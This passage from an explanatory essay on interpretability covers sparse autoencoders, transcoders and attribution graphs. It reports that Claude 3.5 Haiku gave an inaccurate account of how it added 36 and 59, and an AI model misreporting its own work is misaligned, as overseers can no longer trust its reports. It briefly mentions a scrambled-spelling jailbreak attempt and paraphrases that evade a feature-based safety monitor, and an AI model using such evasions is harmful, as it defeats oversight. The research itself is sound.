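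The results for sentences were weaker. McCoy and colleagues also examined general-purpose sentence vectors from networks trained by other researchers, and found that they could approximate these vectors fairly well by treating each sentence as an unordered bag of words. They concluded that the usual training tasks may not be enough to produce robust structure. A network can't copy a sequence without storing its order, but it can often do other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, from the words alone. Whether a vector has recoverable structure therefore seems to depend on what the network had to learn, not on whether its units are invertible.

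Transformers don't need to squeeze a sentence into one vector, because attention can go back to the hidden states of earlier tokens. But attention itself closely resembles Smolensky's unbinding. Leave out the softmax, and a query q that meets keys kⱼ and values vⱼ produces

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a sum of tensor products, with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query unbinds the fillers. Softmax sharpens the selection by giving more weight to the keys that best match the query. This shows that transformers have operations suited to binding and unbinding, but not which roles, if any, they learn.

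Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied that question in 2023 in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave Pythia and LLaMA models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer, a model has to track which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds one tag to the hidden states of Alice and France, and a different tag to those of Bob and Thailand.

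The researchers estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added or subtracted it to swap the tags on either the people or the countries. After either swap, the models placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When the researchers swapped both, the pairs matched again and the models returned to their original answers. They found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the two families. These tags are simpler than tensor products because the model adds them to the content instead of multiplying. Addition is enough because each word keeps its own hidden state.

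*Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, 2025), a study of nine language models on ten binding tasks, found that this account is incomplete for longer texts. In a list of pairs such as "Ann loves pie", a model asked who loves pie can find Ann by the position of her pair. When the list has many pairs, this signal becomes unreliable in the middle. The models then also rely on a lexical mechanism, which finds Ann through the word "pie", and on a direct pointer to Ann. A causal model that combined all three mechanisms predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

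These results show that researchers can find the parts of some structures inside a trained model, exchange them and correctly predict the model's new answer. They don't show that language models are Classical systems, because the models can mix up who loves what in the middle of a list, and Fodor and Pylyshyn would have considered a mind that did this poorly systematic. The researchers also wrote the texts themselves and knew in advance which people, places and pairings to look for, whereas nobody knows what to look for in most of what a language model represents.

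## Can meaningful features be separated once they are mixed?

When nobody knows in advance which parts to look for, researchers have to find them in the hidden states themselves. Saba argues in a post for Communications of the ACM that they can't, because a hidden unit on its own refers to nothing people can understand and a vector has infinitely many decompositions. The first point is often true and the second always is, but something might still single out one decomposition as the right one.

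### Units and directions

Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. Such units are common in language models, so labelling units one by one often fails.

But a property can correspond to a direction that involves many units. Suppose two units represent "French" by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "legal text" by (0.8, −0.6). A French novel gives (0.6, 0.8), an English contract gives (0.8, −0.6), and a French contract gives their sum, (1.4, 0.2). The first unit is active on all three texts, so it doesn't seem to correspond to either property. But if we multiply each vector entry by entry with (0.6, 0.8) and add the products, we get 1 for both French texts and 0 for the English contract.

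According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts by directions like these, so that a hidden state is roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on the current input. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have found representations that don't fit it.

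The choice of directions for decomposing a vector is more constrained inside a feedforward layer than in the residual stream. In a feedforward layer, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which gives the units' own axes a special role. In the residual stream, vectors are only added, so one could rotate its axes, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged.

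### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis holds that models store many more features than a hidden state has dimensions. The directions representing these features can't all be at right angles, so they overlap slightly, and each unit helps represent many features. This would explain polysemantic units, but the hypothesis has not been established for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic units can also arise when there are enough units for every feature to have its own.

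If the hypothesis is right, decomposition gets harder. Two directions at right angles in a plane allow only one way to write each vector. Three directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, allow infinitely many:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Take the hidden state (−1, 1.73). These are some of its decompositions:

| Strength of f₁ | Strength of f₂ | Strength of f₃ | Active features |
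|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths never changes the hidden state. Only one decomposition, 2 times f₂, uses a single feature. Someone who knows that these features rarely occur together can be fairly confident that this decomposition is right.

But if all three features are active at equal strength, the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as when none of them is active. No method can recover them from that vector. Superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

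Whether two active features can be separated depends on whether strengths can be negative. The sum of f₁ and f₂ is (0.5, 0.87), which is also −1 times f₃. If negative strengths are possible, the sparsest decomposition uses only f₃ and misses the two features that are active. If strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, the decomposition is always unique, because of all the sets of three strengths that give the same sum, only one has 0 as its smallest strength.

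### When is the sparsest decomposition unique?

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs signals from few measurements, has a general answer. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that can cancel out to zero. It is 3 in the example. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the rule that a decomposition into k features is the only one with k or fewer if

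k < spark / 2

To see why, suppose two different decompositions of this kind gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k features that equals zero, which is impossible if 2k is less than the spark. In the example, the rule guarantees uniqueness for one active feature but not for two, and uniqueness can fail for two because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃.

The spark is hard to compute for large sets. A simpler measure is the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same or opposite direction. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the bound spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Together with the first rule, this guarantees uniqueness for

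k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits this result to David Donoho and colleagues and notes that the spark condition is generally much stronger. If no overlap exceeds 0.1, the coherence condition covers up to five active features.

That isn't enough for the sets of features that researchers use. Among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.03, so the coherence condition can cover no more than 15 active features, and researchers often allow 40 or more. The spark condition would cover 384 if the directions were random, but only for exact sums. With small errors, a stronger condition is necessary, the restricted isometry property. It requires that for all sparse lists of strengths z,

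(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The columns of D are the feature directions. If δ is small and the condition also holds for the difference between two lists, then lists that differ clearly can't produce nearly the same hidden state.

These results assume that a hidden state is a sum of feature directions, that few features are active at once, and that the active ones don't overlap much. Nobody has proved any of this for language models, and Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in them. The classical results also assume that the directions are known, but researchers have to learn a language model's directions from its hidden states. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that they can sometimes do this even if features outnumber dimensions, but only if each input contains few features and the feature directions are almost at right angles.

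### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the sparsest decomposition of every hidden state by search would take far too long. A sparse autoencoder learns to guess it in one step. It has an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ, for example ReLU, sets most strengths to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

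L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large number of hidden states. The first term is the error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much it counts. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count doesn't change gradually, so it gives training no slope to follow. The columns of W_dec usually have length 1. Otherwise training could lengthen the directions and shrink the strengths, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

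An encoder for the three-feature example can take the dot product of the hidden state with each direction. For (−1, 1.73) this gives −1, 2 and −1, ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 times f₂, which is correct. But for f₁ + f₂ the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but the first would then return 4 times f₂. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that full recovery is possible when features are so sparse that practically only one is active at a time. When more are active, some can be recovered too weakly or not at all.

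The penalty on strengths also makes them too small, a problem called shrinkage, so newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep the k largest strengths, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. Transcoders, a related tool, approximate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding a hidden state. After training, another language model usually reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it.

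### How much does it recover?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several types of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for the layer's 2,304 dimensions. A JumpReLU autoencoder with about 160 features active per token accounted for 85% of the variance in the hidden states. No feature captures the other 15%, so no label describes it.

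A good approximation doesn't show that the features are the right ones. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four leading designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. Features were more crowded in this test than in the Gemma experiment, with about 20 active per 100 dimensions compared with about 7. But real features are probably correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

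They also trained autoencoders on Gemma, keeping the autoencoders' directions close to random starting points. These explained 79% of the variance. For another design, BatchTopK, a language model used the features' labels to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 88% of the time for the restricted autoencoder and 90% for the ordinary one. The restricted autoencoders also matched the ordinary ones in an editing test, which replaces the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

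"Close to random" was a loose restriction, though, since each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. When the directions couldn't turn at all, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. So learning the directions matters, but a readable label and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict" against the method.

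### Does changing a feature do what its label predicts?

If a feature's label is right, strengthening the feature should bring the labelled concept into the model's text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with 500 concepts per layer, taken from the labels of existing features. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 on whether they were fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept. Changing features scored 0.165 overall. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights, scored 0.615. A simpler method, difference in means, also did better, at 0.239. It subtracts the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction.

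Features were also poor at detecting concepts. The score is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Features scored 0.695, compared with 0.942 for a difference in means and 0.914 for a method based on word counts.

Bad labels explain much of the weakness in detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917. But steering didn't improve, so a feature can detect a concept well without being effective for steering the model toward it.

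Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that features steer much better with better labels. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to tags that Stack Exchange users had given their posts, such as "baseball", and chose a suitable strength for each feature. Steering with tags from several forums came close to the LoRA score, though prompting still did better. The gap between steering and prompting nearly closed when the text was scored on whether it included the concept. Their method keeps at most the 50 best matches per forum, so the result shows that some features do what their labels predict but doesn't establish that most do. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) similarly concludes from several studies that feature directions can "sometimes" be used to control a model.

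These experiments don't show that the features are a complete description either. Jørgensen and Hansen add the autoencoder's error back to the hidden state after each change, so the hidden state still contains everything the features miss.

Features also didn't help much with classification. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on hidden states for 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Adding feature-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones gave no consistent improvement, even with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The feature-based classifiers also transferred less well to altered texts than the ordinary ones did. For instance, a classifier for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature labelled as being about materials for scientific experiments. Removing irrelevant features made it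 transfer better.

The better performance of prompting is not a serious objection to using sparse autoencoders for explanation, because a prompt can make a model write about baseball without revealing anything about how the model represents baseball. Difference in means, which also outperforms them, poses a stronger objection because it too finds a direction in the hidden states. But it requires someone to know the concept in advance and collect examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend sparse autoencoders for open-ended exploration and supervised methods when the concept is already known.

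### When the sparsest description is the wrong one

The training objective favours descriptions with few active features, but these may not be the descriptions that people or the model would use. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by (1, 0) and everything else specific to the word "short" by (0, 1). The hidden state for "short" is then (1, 1). Describing it with both features takes a total strength of 2. A single feature for "short" that points along (0.71, 0.71) needs a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

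As a result, the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short". Researchers call this absorption. It makes a feature unreliable, which is easy to overlook because the label still fits nearly every passage where the feature is active.

The number of features also affects what each one means. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement. But splitting can also produce many narrow features that each respond to little more than one word, and the training objective doesn't determine how far the splitting should go.

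Dead features, which never or almost never activate, are less of a problem now. They can make up 10–50% of the features in a badly tuned autoencoder, but they made up about 0.1% in the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues fully trained.

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. For instance, if a model placed the days of the week around a circle, an autoencoder could approximate the circle with several directions, but no particular set would be the right one. The plane containing the circle would be a better unit of explanation.

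### Do different runs find the same features?

If hidden states favour one decomposition, autoencoders that start from different random weights should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses.

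Even if two runs learn similar directions, they may activate different features for the same hidden state. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the features of separate TopK runs on the small model Pythia-160M. The matched directions were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.81 (1 would mean identical). But for a given hidden state, only about 40% of the features active in at least one run were active in both.

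They also prove that two autoencoders find nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign, if both have low enough error, features that occur together satisfy a version of the restricted isometry property, and the features occur in varied enough combinations. The last condition requires that any two features each sometimes occur without the other. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of features that cause absorption.

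Nelson and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to meet these conditions more closely. On artificial vectors that were sparse sums of fixed directions, the overlap between active features rose from 11% to 99.7%. On Pythia, the same design reached only 37.5%, slightly less than the standard design. They attribute the remaining instability to the training process, but Pythia's hidden states may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Barez and colleagues describe another approach, in which the language model is fine-tuned together with the autoencoder and the feature directions are kept at right angles so that the decomposition is unique.

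In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on instability. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% and 30% figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and different numbers of features.

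Removing the stable features harmed the approximation and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

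This is evidence against Saba's claim that no collection of units has a meaning people could discover. When dozens of runs with different random starts arrive at the same direction, something other than the researchers' choice must explain the agreement. The cause could still be in the text rather than in what the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who found features with plausible labels even in transformers with random weights. Researchers therefore need to check both that a feature is stable and how changing it affects what the model does.

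Saba's point about infinitely many decompositions largely holds for the unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these features vary from run to run but together span much the same region of the hidden-state space. In artificial data, the autoencoders also recovered the region that contained a group of true features but not the individual directions. Different runs therefore divide the information in much the same region into different parts.

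## Can the steps of a model's computation be followed through its nonlinearities?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for plural subjects in an early hidden state of "The keys to the cabinet", and a feature for the word "are" in a late one. These features describe the two states, but not how the model computed the later one from the earlier one. That computation passes through feedforward layers, whose units apply GELU or SiLU to their pre-activations and often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder doesn't explain this step, because it only reconstructs the hidden state it is given as input.

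A transcoder imitates the step itself. It reads the vector h that enters a feedforward layer and approximates what the layer adds to the residual stream:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

These are the equations of a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the layer's output instead of its input. The vector a holds the activations of thousands of features, nearly all of them 0. The function σ is still nonlinear, but it acts on features that people can often label instead of on the model's own units.

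The connection between features in different layers is then linear, if we leave aside attention and normalisation for now. Suppose the plural-subject feature has an activation of 2 and writes along (0.5, 1), and the "are" feature in a later layer reads along (1, 0.4). Since 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.9, the plural-subject feature adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 to the pre-activation of the "are" feature.

### Features that write to many layers

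Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. If h_ℓ is the hidden state that layer ℓ reads and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of that layer's output, then

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

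JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise gives 0. Training minimises

L = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i‖ a_i)

where y_ℓ is the layer's real output, i runs over all features, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second term comes close to counting the active features, and a very strong activation costs hardly more than a fairly strong one.

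Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their features can write to many layers. Models often repeat the same information in layer after layer so that it doesn't get drowned out as the residual stream grows. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in the first layer. But the model may really go through those steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw signs that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter explanation hides.

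The cross-layer transcoders had up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for Haiku had about 235 active features per token and a normalised error of 21.7%.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing every feedforward layer of a model with a transcoder's approximation gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and the best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most probable next token on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a different set of prompts, so the figure depends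 on what people test.

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold these constant, as Golden did. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the real output and the transcoder's output as an error term. Every output of the local replacement model then matches the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

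The exact match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every layer.

The attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most probable next tokens. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

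A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, both straight along the residual stream and through the frozen attention layers. A feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose the "are" feature gets 1.8 from the plural-subject feature, 0.5 from the embedding of "keys" and −0.3 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 2.0, and if its threshold is 1, it is active.

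JumpReLU can't be inverted, but this doesn't affect the attribution graph, because the graph starts from the recorded pre-activation. Golden's traces also start from recorded values, but they multiply everything into one matrix per token, whereas an attribution graph keeps the intermediate features.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the edges' signs and rescale them so that the edges entering each node add up to 1. If a token then supplies half of a feature's input and the feature supplies 40% of an output's input, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

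B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then discard the weakest edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers can test by changing features in that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas through features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

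### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly where a feature is active. From these plots, the team learned that one feature was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Going by sample texts alone, they had thought it detected sums ending in 5.

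The graph contains several paths that run in parallel. Some estimate how large the sum is, and others work out its last digit:

| Path | Reads from the numbers | Combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |
| Size | Rough size of each number | "About 36 plus about 60" | The sum is near 92 |

Later features combine the two results. Of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

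The features in the third column work like entries in a lookup table, and they depend on the nonlinearity. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is a contribution u(x) from the first number, plus a contribution v(y) from the second, plus a constant. Then

pre(1, 4) + pre(2, 3) = pre(1, 3) + pre(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. With a threshold of 0, a feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs a step in between. A feature for one specific pair is possible. If a final 6 and a final 9 each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the feature is active only when both are present.

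This unit is like the earlier one with two keys, and "active if one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" describes it completely. The nonlinear function is part of this explanation, although Saba treats it as the point where explanation breaks down.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Haiku. Reversing "ends in 6" weakened the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit, 9, was still correct, and the last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Reversing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

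Saba's robot without rules answers an arithmetic problem by finding the most similar one in a table. Haiku also looks things up, but mainly the sums of pairs of final digits, of which there are only 100, and it combines them with a separate estimate. It also uses the same table entry in texts that look nothing like arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

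The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help the model use 9 as an intermediate result instead, and it answers 27. A search for the most similar example seems unlikely to explain these cases.

Saba is partly right that the model doesn't follow the rules people learn at school. It also can't report what it does. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, although the graph showed the same parallel paths as before. The explanation was plausible but didn't describe what the model had done. Other people could still explain the model's computation, as they can a pocket calculator's, even though the model couldn't.

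But there may be more than one good explanation. Ameisen and colleagues mention Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe addition in language models as several calculations on circles, like a clock hand that returns to 0 after 10 or 100. Ameisen and colleagues consider this account largely compatible with their own, and say that nothing guarantees their features are the simplest way to divide up the computation.

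### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even those cases cover only a small part of what the model did.

Much of what is missing concerns attention, because the graphs, like Golden's traces, hold attention weights constant without explaining them. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year.

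*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to close this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to attribution graphs. Queries and keys are both built from the hidden states' features, so one can write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair could be "this word is Aunt" and "the word before this was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 200 features at each of two positions give 40,000.

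Error terms leave another gap, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one case, somebody tried to get around Haiku's safety training by scrambling the spelling of a request for malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. When someone asks Haiku a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to know that the "can't answer" features were suppressed.

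Labels can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" in a simplified graph therefore stands for a group of narrower features, which vary from prompt to prompt.

### How well do the graphs predict the model?

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right. They also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but over several layers they diverged greatly, especially in size.

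Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic, because the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights in both, as long as attention stays frozen in both. Effects that pass through several features, and changes in the model's answer, do test the graph. But the researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and they chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The change from 95 to 98 is therefore good evidence that the last-digit path exists, but not that the graph gives the path's strength correctly.

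Circuits small enough to understand can leave out most of a behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who traced circuits of sparse autoencoder features for tasks such as matching verbs to their subjects. One can score a circuit by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted scored only 0.21, where 1 means full performance.

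Other groups have since used the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released it for models with public weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, cross-layer transcoders revealed interesting structure with little guidance, though there were hints that they break a mechanism down differently from other sparse networks. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) extended the method to multilingual text, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to a model that also processes images.

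Newer work automates the labelling. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to describe and group the features in graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. *ADAG* (2026) also describes groups automatically. On an addition prompt, switching off its group labelled "correct even sums" left 42 as the most probable answer, at 74%, and switching off "correct large addition" left it at 70%. The answer could have survived because many paths support it or because the labels are wrong, so switching off one group at a time can't show whether the labels are right.

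### Do the features survive a change of wording?

If a feature reflects what a model computes, a harmless change of wording shouldn't usually replace it with an unrelated one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff tested this on sparse autoencoders for five open models and on transcoders for four of them. They call both "interpretable replacement networks".

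The researchers picked one word with many meanings in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and changed the text before it in three ways. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, the next replaced every content word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 most active features at the chosen word before and after each change. The score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

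| Model | Network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
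| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These are averages over layers. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's score fell to 0.27 when one word was replaced with a synonym and to 0.05 when the whole text was rephrased. A score of 0.05 means that only about two of the 20 features remained.

However, the scores overstate how much ordinary rewording changes the features. Ladner and Althoff recorded the hidden states for all the paraphrases, noted the lowest and highest value of each entry, and searched the whole box between these limits for the vector that changed the features most. If two paraphrases give (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may not belong to any text. The scores may still understate the largest change possible inside the box, since the search can miss the vector that causes it.

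The same applies to their most striking example, a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. For the original sentence, four of the top eight features in Gemma 2 2B had biological labels. The box came from word swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", and a search inside it found a vector for which none of those four features was in the top eight. A safety system that looked for biological features in that vector would have missed the request. But the top eight for the original sentence also included a feature for copyright and licensing, so the reading was already somewhat unclear.

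### Proving how far a replacement is off

Ladner and Althoff also computed bounds on how far a replacement network can differ from the layer it replaces. For a transcoder with output TC(h), they look for the smallest δ such that no entry of MLP(h) − TC(h) exceeds δ in absolute value for any h in the box. For an autoencoder, they compare h with its reconstruction. Their software proves that the gap never exceeds δ by following the entire box through the network at once, because testing individual vectors can only show that the gap is at least a certain size.

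Verification software handles a nonlinear function by enclosing its curve in a band around a straight line. For example, if a pre-activation z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is always within 0.25 of the line 0.5z + 0.25. The software passes the line and the margin of error to the next step. It can therefore prove a bound that holds for infinitely many inputs without inverting anything, but the margins grow from step to step, so the bound can be much larger than the true value.

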